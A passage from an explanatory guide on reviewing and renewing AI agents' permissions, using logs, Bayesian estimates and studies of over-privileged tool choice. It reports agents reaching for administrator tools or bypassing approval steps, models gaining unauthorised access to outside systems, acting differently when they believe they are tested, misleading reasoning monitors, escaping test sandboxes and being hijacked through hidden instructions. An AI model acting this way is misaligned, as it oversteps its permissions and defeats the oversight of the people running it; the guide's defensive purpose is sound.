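The theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift in August 2025 supports a narrower conclusion, though it is often mentioned alongside such cases. Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records in Salesforce. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that between 8 and 18 August attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to export these records from many companies, then searched them for passwords and cloud keys. Google's investigators said more than 700 organisations were potentially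 affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

An access review would almost certainly not have prevented the theft at a company that used Drift every day. The sponsor would have correctly confirmed that the sales team needed the connection, and the attackers would have stolen a token for the renewed permission. A review would have helped a company that had stopped using Drift but left it connected, since nobody would have had a reason to keep the connection. At other companies, a review might have reduced the loss if the reviewer had noticed that the connection could read more records than a chat assistant needed and had restricted it. Removal by default would have protected a company still using Drift only if its sponsor had happened not to answer the last review before the theft.

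It is unclear how many organisations leave agents' access in place. Delinea surveyed IT and security leaders for a 2026 report. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, and only 36% of IT respondents could always trace access to sensitive data back to the person who had authorised it. Delinea sells access-control software, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, and Help Net Security gives no sample size. The 42% figure covers only the end of a session, so it doesn't show how many of those organisations would catch the leftover access at a later review. The 36% may matter more here, because a system can't send a request for a decision to a sponsor it can't identify.

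### Warning, escalating and suspending first

An organisation doesn't have to choose between keeping a permission indefinitely and deleting it on the day of the deadline. It can warn the sponsor, pass the question to someone else, suspend the permission in a way that is easy to reverse, and delete it only if nobody objects. For the refund permission, the timetable might be:

| Date | What happens |
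|---|---|
| 1 March | The system asks Priya Shah for a decision |
| 16 March | She gets a reminder, which states what will happen if she doesn't answer |
| 1 April | The request passes to the operations director, and the permission still works |
| 15 April | The system suspends the permission, staff issue refunds, and the support desk gets a message explaining why |
| 15 May | The system deletes the permission, and the entry stays on the list so that someone can grant it again |

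Suppose the reminder and the escalation get correct answers for 70 of the 120 unanswered permissions, in the same proportions as before. The organisation removes 42 unneeded permissions and renews 28 needed ones. It then suspends the remaining 50, of which 20 are needed. This interrupts 20 pieces of work instead of 48, and the organisation can restore each of them quickly. The drawback is that the unneeded permissions last two weeks longer in this timetable. Even if the escalation got no answers, the organisation would be no worse off than under removal by default, apart from the delay.

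Each step can fail, though. Halfway through the review, Microsoft sends a reminder to reviewers who haven't finished, but only if the administrator has turned reminders on. Escalation helps little if the second person knows nothing about the agent, which can easily happen when nobody tells a manager that sponsorship has passed to them. In Okta, adding a second reviewer doesn't escalate an unanswered request, so somebody would have to build the escalation separately or follow up by phone.

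Several existing features already suspend access first. When a review denies a guest user's access, Microsoft can block the guest from signing in for 30 days, during which an administrator can restore the account, and then delete it. Entra can also deactivate an application, which then gets no new tokens but keeps its settings and permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026). The preview policy for inactive agents disables an agent after 90 days without activity and deletes it after 455, according to Entra Diff. Unlike the 30-day block for guests, that one-year pause is long enough for the annual tax return to come round.

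All three features suspend a whole account or application. To suspend a single permission, an organisation may have to remove it and keep a precise record of it, so that someone can restore it unchanged. That person must also be available. If the system suspends permissions on a Friday evening and the only person who can restore them works Monday to Friday, the shop's agent could be without them all weekend, even though the suspension is reversible.

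### Services that can't stop

Some permissions shouldn't end just because nobody answers, even with all these steps. Suppose another of the shop's agents holds suspicious orders before they ship. If its permission lapses on a Saturday, the shop may send out two days' worth of goods bought with stolen cards, and restoring the permission on Monday won't bring them back. If the refund permission lapses, customers only wait longer for their money. An exception is justified when a short interruption would do serious damage that nobody can undo, and that damage is likely to be greater than the harm from keeping the permission a few weeks longer. The agent's importance to the business isn't enough by itself, since staff can take over much important work for a day.

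The organisation should decide on these exceptions in advance, and the sponsor shouldn't be able to create one by failing to answer. For each excepted permission, the list should name someone to phone when the deadline passes, and a deputy. The permission then continues for a fixed period, say 14 days, during which one of them must decide. If neither can be reached, the question goes to whoever is in charge of the service that day, who may be able to narrow the permission temporarily. For instance, the fraud agent could still hold orders but no longer cancel them.

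The exceptions list only works if it is short. If 12 of the 400 permissions are on it and 4 of those go unanswered, someone can telephone about all 4 in a morning. If 200 are on it, the calls won't happen, and the organisation will in practice be keeping permissions by default again. The organisation should replace a sponsor who twice fails to answer for a permission on this list, because an agent that must never stop needs a sponsor who can be reached.

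## Evidence that the permission is still needed

When Priya Shah opens the request to review the refund permission, her evidence is usually a log of its use. If the agent issued refunds last week, the shop presumably still needs it to, and if it has issued none since the summer, perhaps the shop doesn't. Both inferences are weaker than they look, and with an AI agent, recent use can be almost worthless as evidence of need.

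### What the logs record

For an agent blueprint, Microsoft gives administrators an audit log, which tracks administrative changes, and a sign-in log, which tracks authentication. Neither shows what an agent did after signing in, so a reviewer needs the activity log of the system the agent acted on. For example, Amazon's CloudTrail service records calls to the interfaces of Amazon's cloud, and the shop's payment system records every refund.

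An entry in an activity log typically gives the account, the operation, the resource and the time. Someone, or more often a program, then matches the entries to the permissions on the list. For the support agent, 90 days of entries might look like this:

| Permission | Matching entries | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Read any order | 6,140 | Daily use |
| Refund up to £200 on any order | 212, the largest for £64, all on domestic orders | Regular use, far below the limit |
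| Delete customer records | 0 | No use, or no logging |

The refund entries show that the agent used the permission, but never for an amount near £200 or for an order from abroad. Priya will want to know this if she is thinking of narrowing the permission.

The zero in the last row may only mean that the log didn't record the permission's use. Many services log every change but log reads only if an administrator turns that on, because storing so many reads is expensive. A permission to read the customer database can therefore look unused for a year even though the agent uses it every hour. The simplest check is to have the agent perform the action once on a dummy record and see whether an entry appears in the log.

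A log can also attach an action to the wrong account. The support agent and the returns agent share the payment tool's API key, so if the payment log identifies only the key, the returns agent might have issued all 212 refunds. With delegated access, the log may name the employee the agent acted for, which makes the agent look idle and the employee unusually busy. The agent's runtime can fill some of these gaps by recording which agent requested each tool call. If the runtime's record shows the support agent calling the refund tool at 14:02 and the payment log shows a refund at 14:02, the support agent probably issued that refund.

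Longer chains of effects are harder to follow. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a single action by an agent can have effects across tools, other agents and outside services. Any one system's log may cover only the first of these effects.

Logs can also overstate use. Some teams run a nightly check that calls every tool to see whether it responds, which makes every permission look recently used. Whoever matches the entries should exclude these checks and any calls the system refused.

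### Tools that find unused access

IAM Access Analyzer does this matching for Amazon's cloud, AWS, and lists the permissions that an agent hasn't used, based on its activity in CloudTrail. According to *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025), the tool also shows when each policy (a document that sets out permissions) was last used, and can write a new policy from an account's recent activity. The paper warns that a policy written this way may be too strict, in which case an administrator can loosen it. Google's cloud has a comparable tool, the IAM recommender.

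An "unused" finding from any of these tools means little without the number of days it covers, so the list should record that window next to the finding. AWS's guidance for agents doesn't prescribe a window, but it recommends keeping activity data in a long-term store, which lets a reviewer look back further when the work is infrequent.

Unused access is very common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. It found that 18.8% held unneeded permissions that they could use to gain further privileges. Twelve applications had unused permissions for evading security defences.

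Some of the other 99% of permissions may have been for work that hadn't come up yet, so the 1% figure doesn't show that they were unnecessary. It does suggest that most permissions will show no activity at most reviews, so a reviewer needs to know how much a lack of activity proves about whether a permission is still needed.

### How much disuse proves

Suppose the support agent has permission to delete customer records because customers sometimes ask the shop to erase their data. These requests arrive at random, about four a year, or one every 91 days on average. The agent has deleted nothing for 90 days. Priya first needs to know how often a 90-day gap would occur if the shop still needed the permission.

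Let r be the average number of uses per day, here 1/91, and T the length of the window in days. Divide the window into n short, equal periods, each with a chance of about rT/n of containing a use. If the periods are independent, the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches

$$P(\text{no use in } T \mid \text{needed}) = e^{-rT}$$

A permission that the shop needs would look unused at 37% of reviews that covered the previous 90 days.

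Priya wants the reverse, the chance that the shop needs the permission given that the agent hasn't used it. This also depends on how likely a need seemed before she looked at the log. Say she would have put it at 30%, because the shop has been moving erasure requests to its legal team. If the agent never uses a permission that the shop doesn't need, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{needed} \mid \text{no use in } T) = \frac{0.3\,e^{-rT}}{0.3\,e^{-rT} + 0.7}$$

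| Days without use | Chance of this if the shop needs the permission | Chance that the shop needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 90 | 37% | 14% |
| 180 | 14% | 6% |
| 365 | 2% | Under 1% |

So 90 days of disuse is evidence that the permission is no longer needed, but far from proof. Whether 14% is low enough to justify removal depends on how much harm would come from wrongly removing the permission and from wrongly keeping it. The starting estimate matters too. If Priya had started at 60%, her estimate would still be 36% after 90 days and 17% after 180.

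By the same formula, the chance of an empty window falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so the window should be roughly three times the average gap between uses. A need that arises every 91 days requires about 273 days of logs. A 90-day window is long enough only for work that comes up about once a month or more often.

Real requests tend to bunch together. After a data breach, 50 customers might ask for erasure in one week and nobody for the next eight months. For the same yearly total, bunched requests leave more windows empty than the formula predicts, so a needed permission will look idle more often than the table suggests.

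Priya can often judge this better by counting the occasions for using the permission as well as the uses. If the shop received two erasure requests in those 90 days and staff handled both, it has managed without the agent's permission, and the case for removal is strong. If it received none, the agent would have deleted nothing whether or not the shop still needs the permission, so the empty log isn't evidence and her estimate should stay at 30%. She can count the requests in the customer inbox but not in the agent's log.

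### Microsoft's inactivity policy

Microsoft's preview policy for inactive agents notifies an agent's owner at 60 days, disables the agent at 90 and deletes it at 455, according to Daily.Entra.News, which summarises changes to Microsoft's documentation. Administrators can enable the policy, decide which agents it covers and choose fallback recipients for the notices. They should choose at least one, because an agent that nobody has used for two months may well have no owner.

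The calculation for a single permission also applies to a whole agent. An agent that gets one job every 91 days on average has a 52% chance, after any given job, of going 60 days without another, and a 37% chance of going 90 days. The policy would probably disable it within a year, even though somebody needs it. An owner who reads the warning at 60 days has a month to prevent this.

Once the policy has disabled an agent, its inactivity over the remaining 365 days is no longer evidence of whether there is work for it, because a disabled agent can't act. The evidence during that period is whether anyone asks for the agent back, which depends on people noticing that it is gone.

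The policy will miss an unused permission if the agent works every day, as will the sign-in recommendations in Microsoft's access reviews. Microsoft staff told customers in March 2026 that access reviews could also use inactivity signals, and an administrator should check whether those signals have the same limit.

### Yearly work and emergencies

The formula assumes that work arrives at random, which is wrong for work with a fixed date, such as the accounts agent's tax return each January. A review every June covering the previous 90 days will always find the tax permission unused, but removing it would be a mistake because the agent will need it again in January.

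A 12-month window is slightly too short for a permission used once a year. Suppose the agent filed a return on 10 January 2027, and a review takes place on 20 January 2028, before it has filed the next one. A 365-day window reaches back only to 20 January 2027, so the permission looks unused. A window of 13 or 14 months allows for some variation in the filing date.

If the logs don't go back that far, or the agent is too new to have been through a full year, the sponsor can give a dated forecast instead, such as "to file the tax return between 5 and 31 January 2028". Unlike the usual "we may need it later", a dated forecast can turn out to be wrong. If the agent hasn't used the permission by 31 January, the sponsor has to explain why or give up the permission. The shop can also set the permission to expire shortly after that date, so that nobody has to remember to check.

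Emergency permissions have neither a date nor a meaningful rate. The fraud agent's right to freeze every order during an attack might go unused for five years and then prevent a large loss in one afternoon. The shop can get better evidence by simulating an attack on a test system and checking whether the agent has to freeze every order to stop it or only hold the suspicious ones.

### Studies of removal based on usage

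Several studies have used past activity to work out which permissions an account should have, though for people and ordinary cloud services, not AI agents. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) treats the problem as a balance between over-privilege (having permissions the account doesn't need) and under-privilege (lacking permissions it does need). The paper compares three algorithms for generating policies, one deliberately naive and two that use machine learning, on 5.2 million entries from AWS audit logs.

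A later patent application, *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (2020), describes two learning methods of this kind. The first groups users who behave alike and gives everyone in a group every permission that any member has used. A user who fits no group gets only the permissions they have used themselves. The second trains a classifier, such as a decision tree, on past activity to predict which permissions each user will need.

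Grouping could be useful for agents that are copies of one another. If nine of ten identical support agents have deleted a customer record, the tenth may need to do so one day. But if one agent regularly uses a permission when it doesn't need to, grouping would give that permission to all ten.

*Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) describes a policy test that separates an observation period from an operation period. Software writes a policy from the logs of the first period, and the researchers score it against what users did in the second. They ran this test on 4.7 million AWS log events. The patent application describes scoring by precision, the share of granted permissions that users went on to use, and recall, the share of the permissions they used that the policy had granted. Low precision means over-privilege, and low recall means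 under-privilege. An F measure combines precision and recall in one number.

An invented example shows how the length of the observation period trades one error for the other. Suppose an agent will use 10 permissions next month, and the shop grants it whatever it used during the observation period:

| Observation period | Permissions granted | Of these, used next month | Precision | Recall | F measure |
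|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 180 days | 15 | 9 | 60% | 90% | 72% |

Extending the period further into the past can only add permissions to such a policy, so recall can't fall, but precision usually falls. The shorter period has the higher F measure here. A team that can't tolerate interruptions might still prefer the longer period, because with it the agent lacks one permission it needs instead of two.

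These scores treat a permission as excess if nobody used it in the operation period, and that inference can be wrong here just as it can at a review. A policy that sensibly kept the accounts agent's tax permission would get a worse score for it in every month except January.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* presents IAM-PolicyRefiner, a tool that starts with an administrator's existing policy and looks for the least permissive modification that still allows everything in the access history. On policies attached to AWS roles, it took less than a minute per role. The refined policies also allowed requests that the researchers had left out of the history as a test, so they were not limited to the exact requests in the log. That is encouraging for routine work, but it doesn't show that such a policy would allow a task that comes up once a year.

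All these methods depend on the future resembling the past, which is less likely for an agent after its model or prompt changes. They also treat the permissions an account used as the ones it needed, which is nearly true for a backup program with fixed code.

### Why use does not prove need

An agent often has several ways to do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about someone's calendar. A tool that reads only the calendar can answer it, but so can one that searches the whole workspace, including emails and files. If the agent uses the second tool, the log will show that it used its access to email, even though the question didn't require it.

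To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three had more privilege than it required. The other three could return temporary errors, such as a lost connection, to imitate everyday faults. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all the ordinary ones.

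Six of the 11 models tested did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made this behavior more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Most models were more inclined to use administrator access or bypass an approval step than to act on users or systems outside the task. Reviewers should therefore be most doubtful about a record of use when the permission grants administrator access or lets the agent bypass an approval step. Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. It lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% for another.

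Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They also counted cases where an agent tried all three ordinary tools before using a powerful one. Each ordinary tool failed once and worked on the second attempt, so a powerful tool was never necessary, but Kimi K2.5 used one in 87.3% of scenarios and Qwen3.5-397B in 77.2%. The errors were largely responsible, at least for the two small Qwen models that the researchers also tested without errors. Those models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when nothing failed, and in 70.4% and 87.7% when the ordinary tools failed.

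If an agent behaved like this, the powerful permission would appear to be in constant use in its log, and both the sponsor and an automatic tool would classify the permission as needed.

The rates are a poor guide to any particular agent. The tools were simulated, and real ones don't all fail on the first call. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was also 55.9% in the first study but 12.9% in the second, where it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. An agent with a low rate may also complete few scenarios. Without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of them in the second study, because it usually stopped and reported the errors instead of trying again.

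Even a low rate can make a record of use almost worthless as evidence. The second study measured a rate of 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting only powerful tools chosen before all the ordinary ones. Suppose the shop's support agent uses its right to delete customer records unnecessarily in 1.5% of its tasks, whether or not the shop also has a real need for it. Over 200 independent tasks, the chance that this happens at least once is

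$$1 - 0.985^{200} \approx 95\%$$

If the agent does those 200 tasks in 90 days, Priya should expect to see deletions in the log whether or not the shop needs the permission. Finding some would therefore raise her estimate of the probability that it does from 30% to only 31%. With a program that never uses a permission unnecessarily, one deletion would have shown that the shop needs it. An empty log would still lower her estimate to 14%, because unnecessary deletions are equally likely with and without a real need.

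Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent borrows extra permissions on a lease and its usage can prompt changes to what it holds permanently. The agent's owner gets a proposal to make a permission standing if the agent has borrowed it in a large enough share of recent tasks, and a proposal to remove a standing permission if the agent hasn't used it during a review window. Either proposal only starts a review. They accept recurrent use as evidence that the agent needs the permission, but not that holding it permanently is safe. The experiments on tool choice suggest that recurrent use isn't enough to show even need unless someone has checked what the agent used the permission for.

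### Could the agent do the same work with less?

A reviewer can make that check by picking about 20 logged uses at random and finding out what the agent was trying to achieve in each. Suppose the support agent did delete 20 customer records last quarter. Priya looks them up and finds that 16 were duplicates, which the agent could have merged, and three were old test accounts, which it could have marked as inactive. Only the last, a customer's request for erasure, required a deletion.

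The entries just before each use can also show whether the agent turned to the powerful permission after an ordinary tool had failed. If it did, the shop may need to repair that tool more than renew the permission.

When the log doesn't show whether the permission is still needed, the owner can repeat the task in a test environment without it. An agent may take a different route each time, so one success or failure isn't enough. Zhou and Zhang describe SkillScope, a research system that applies the same idea to skills by replaying tasks to judge whether a skill's actions exceed the permissions the task needs.

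A less disruptive test leaves the permission in place and gives the agent better guidance. In the second study of tool choice, Parkinson and colleagues labelled every tool with its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed it. The labels worked better with an instruction to prefer the least privilege. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of the scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

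In one scenario, the agent had to publish an article. With no guidance, Qwen3.5-397B tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With the labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before switching to the same powerful one. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. The shop could add the same kind of labels and instruction for a few weeks before a review. If the agent stops deleting records and still finishes its work, it didn't need the permission. If it keeps deleting them, Priya has learned little, because Qwen3.5-397B still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios even with both changes.

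A sample of 20 can miss rare uses. If the log held thousands of deletions and none of the 20 sampled was necessary, the true share of necessary deletions could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate a sample of 20 would miss them all about 5% of the time. If a permission has rare but important uses, the reviewer should search the log for them as well as taking a sample.

It can be hard to tell which of two ways of working needs less permission. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that can process records locally or send them to a hosted service, which discloses them to someone else. Similarly, the support agent could stop deleting customer records and forward each erasure request to an outside company. It would no longer need permission to delete records, but it would need permission to send customers' personal details outside the shop.

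## Evidence that the agent can be trusted with the permission

Suppose Priya Shah has confirmed that the shop still needs its support agent to issue refunds, and now has to judge whether the agent is reliable enough to keep doing so. In a little over eight months it has issued 600 refunds, and nobody has reported a harmful one, meaning a refund that a careful member of staff would have refused. The lack of reports isn't enough to justify renewing the permission. An agent that wrongly refunds one order in 300 would still make no mistakes in 600 refunds about 13% of the time, and an agent whose mistakes nobody notices would always have a clean record.

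### What 600 clean refunds show

Let p be the chance that a refund is harmful. If the refunds are independent of one another, the chance that n of them are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. A common convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies

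$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent has handled n refunds without an error, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 600 refunds the bound is 0.5%, or one refund in 200. The agent's true error rate may be zero, but 600 refunds are too few to rule out any rate below 0.5%.

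Whether 0.5% is low enough depends on how serious the harm is. The agent issues about 850 refunds a year, so at that rate about four would be harmful, and the payment system caps each refund at £200. The shop could probably accept that, but it could not accept wrongly deleting one customer record in 200.

The calculation also assumes that the shop would have noticed every harmful refund. That is unlikely, because a customer who gets money they aren't owed has no reason to complain. If monitoring catches only a share s of harmful refunds, the chance that a refund is both harmful and caught is sp. The clean record limits sp, so

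$$p \approx \frac{3}{sn}$$

If monitoring catches 60%, the bound rises to 3/360, or about 0.83%.

| Clean uses | Upper bound if monitoring catches everything | Upper bound if it catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 60 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.83% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% |

The shop would need about 30,000 clean refunds to support a rate of one in 10,000, even if it detected every error. At the agent's present pace, that would take 35 years.

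Good monitoring can matter more than a record with no known mistakes. Suppose a second agent also issues 600 refunds, but staff check every one properly and find one harmful refund. The 3 in the formula then becomes about 4.7, so the bound is 0.79%, slightly lower than the 0.83% for the agent with no known mistakes and weaker monitoring.

The shop can estimate s by planting refunds it knows to be wrong among those the monitor checks. If the monitor catches 30 out of 50, s is about 60%. With so few trials, though, s could easily be below half, which would put the bound above 1%. The monitor may also do worse on mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

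An organisation can overestimate how many incidents it catches even when it searches hard. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed, so the first search had caught at most three-quarters of the incidents. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as severe.

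A permission the agent has never used has no track record, however well the agent has done with its other permissions. A rarely used permission provides little evidence. If the accounts agent has filed five annual tax returns correctly, the exact formula still gives an upper bound of 45% on its error rate.

### When the calculation doesn't apply

The 600 refunds may not be independent. Suppose they went to buyers of 30 faulty products, 20 per product, and the agent treated everyone with the same product alike. Then it made only 30 separate decisions, and the bound is about 10%. In practice, the agent's decisions about one product will be similar but not identical, so the right bound is between 0.5% and 10%.

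Pooling the records of several agents raises the same difficulty. Ten copies of the support agent would build a record ten times as fast, but if they read one another's case notes, a mistake by one can spread to the rest. Agents may also work together without anyone intending it. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), some of OpenAI's agents collaborated with others after escaping restricted test environments.

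The 600 customers were probably all ordinary people with broken kettles, so how the agent treated them is hardly any evidence of how it would treat a message written to manipulate it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, a released product that could use a computer for its user. The team found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time, which even millions of harmless sessions would not have revealed.

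Some actions are so destructive that no realistic record could justify permitting them. If one mistake could wipe out the whole customer database, an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the chance of error per use is still too high, and the shop can't collect enough clean uses to lower it much further. Tests can also miss rare failures. After an experiment in which Claude worked on reducing alignment failures, meaning cases where a model acts against its developers' intentions, Anthropic cautioned that some of these failures may be so rare that no benchmark exists to measure them. For such destructive actions, the shop needs a safeguard that works even if the agent fails, such as a backup the agent can't reach.

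An agent may also behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In the incidents Anthropic reported, the instructions said there was no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later recreated the scenario in an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world. A test may overstate the risk if the model is more reckless because it thinks nothing is real, or understate it if the model is more careful because it thinks examiners are watching.

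Researchers are trying to narrow the gap between tests and real use. The index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists work on a "realism win rate", which measures how easily test transcripts can be distinguished from real ones, and on whether giving the tester material from real deployments improves that rate.

### A record belongs to one configuration

Suppose the shop moved its support agent to a new model after the first 500 of the 600 refunds. The new model has handled only 100 refunds, with no detected mistakes, so the upper bound on its mistake rate is 3%, or 5% if monitoring catches only 60% of mistakes.

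Evidence that an agent can be trusted applies to the configuration that produced it, meaning the combination of model, instructions, tools and data sources. A new model can behave differently even when the rest of the configuration stays the same. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) compares a model built to work alone for very long periods with earlier ones. When the earlier models met a restriction in their sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way out. A long record with the earlier models would have been evidence that the sandbox was adequate for them, but a poor guide to whether it was adequate for the new model.

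A change to the agent's surroundings can affect one model strongly and another very little. When Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue an attack if there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The clues were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but an instruction that restrained the old model may not restrain its replacement.

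Which evidence the shop has to collect again depends on what it changed:

| Change | What becomes doubtful | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | How the agent chooses actions, including what it does when something blocks it | All tests, and the count of clean uses from zero |
| Rewritten instructions | How it understands the job | Ordinary and borderline cases, and attack tests |
| New tool | How it combines the tool with permissions it already has | Tasks where either the old or the new tool would work, and attack tests through the new one |
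| New data source, such as a public inbox | How it handles text from strangers | Attack tests with instructions hidden in that source |

The shop shouldn't have to discard eight months of evidence because someone corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions. For a small change, the owner can run the same set of cases before and after. If 200 varied cases come out the same way both times, then by the rule of three the change probably affects at most 1.5% of similar cases, and Priya can reasonably give the older record some weight. She can't run this test for changes she doesn't hear about. A supplier may update a hosted model without changing its name, so the list of permissions should include the exact version where the supplier gives one.

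The length of the agent's tasks also matters. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A record of handling complaints that take five minutes each is therefore weak support for letting the agent work through a backlog all weekend, even with the same model and tools.

OpenAI must similarly revise its safety report on a model if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

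### Tests in a copy of the real environment

A new configuration has no track record, and building one with real customers exposes them to its mistakes. The shop can instead copy its order and payment systems, fill the copy with invented customers and run the agent there. The agent could handle 3,000 complaints in a week. If none ended in a harmful refund, the upper bound on the rate of harmful refunds would be 0.1%, provided that the copy resembled the shop's systems and the complaints resembled real ones.

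One run of each case isn't enough, just as when testing whether the agent needs a permission. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

Test cases that the agent can't solve within its permissions are especially useful. For example, a customer might be owed £300 when the agent can refund only £200. The agent should pass the case to staff, and the test will show whether it instead splits the refund in two. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cyber security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, but it has since added one.

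The shop also has to make sure its copy is separate, or a test may refund real money. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its less restricted models to check the isolation before every evaluation and to keep the keys for the model outside the environment. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

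No test copy matches the real system completely. Real customers write things that nobody thought to invent, and the agent may notice that every order number starts with TEST. A good result justifies a limited trial with real customers, but it can't replace the record from that trial.

### Attack tests

In an attack test, someone tries to make the agent misuse its permission. The shop might send its agent 100 complaints containing hidden instructions to refund a different order. If the agent follows any of these instructions, the shop has found a weakness and can repair it.

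If all 100 attempts fail, such an attack could still succeed up to 3% of the time, by the rule of three. A real attacker can keep trying, and with a 3% chance on each attempt, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time. The attacker can also switch to a method that the shop didn't test.

The result of an attack test depends heavily on who attacks and for how long. CAISI's team at first believed that the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, and if it had stopped there, its report would have been much more reassuring. When a supplier tells Priya that its agent has passed an attack test, she should ask who did the testing, how much time they had, and whether they tested the same tools and data sources the shop uses.

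### Sampled review of actions

The best evidence of how the agent does its real work comes from examining that work. Suppose Priya picks 100 of the 600 refunds at random, compares each with the order, the complaint and the returns policy, and finds nothing wrong. She can then be fairly confident that at most about 16 of the 600, or just under 3%, were harmful. That is a much weaker bound than 0.5%, but because she chose the sample at random, it doesn't depend on the monitor or on the refunds being independent. It does depend on her recognising a bad refund, and it covers only past refunds.

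A sample can miss rare but serious events. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest incident known at the time went undetected for about three months. The shop should therefore check every refund close to the limit and sample the rest.

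Some harm appears only in a sequence of actions. Twelve refunds to the same customer may each look reasonable when a reviewer sees them one at a time, so some of the sample should consist of whole tasks or whole customer histories.

Priya should look at what the agent did before she reads its explanation. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning to look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Questioning the agent afterwards is not much more reliable. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers, and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they had said.

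### Near misses and denied attempts

An attempt that the payment system blocks, such as the £2,000 refund, shows Priya what the agent would have done without the limit. Such attempts are usually more common than actual harm, so she is more likely to have some to count. Three attempts in 600 tasks give an estimated rate of about 0.5%, with an upper bound of about 1.3%. A record with no harmful refunds and three blocked attempts is evidence that the limit works and evidence against raising it.

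An action that fails by accident deserves the same attention. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model issued a command that would have stopped every process it could, but the command timed out. OpenAI rated this action, and the others its safeguards missed, as low severity. A reviewer should still consider what the command would have done if it had worked, since the agent did not choose the timeout.

People often dismiss warnings of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Staff traced the alert to agents moving through the network but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes treated correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the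 environments stayed in use for longer.

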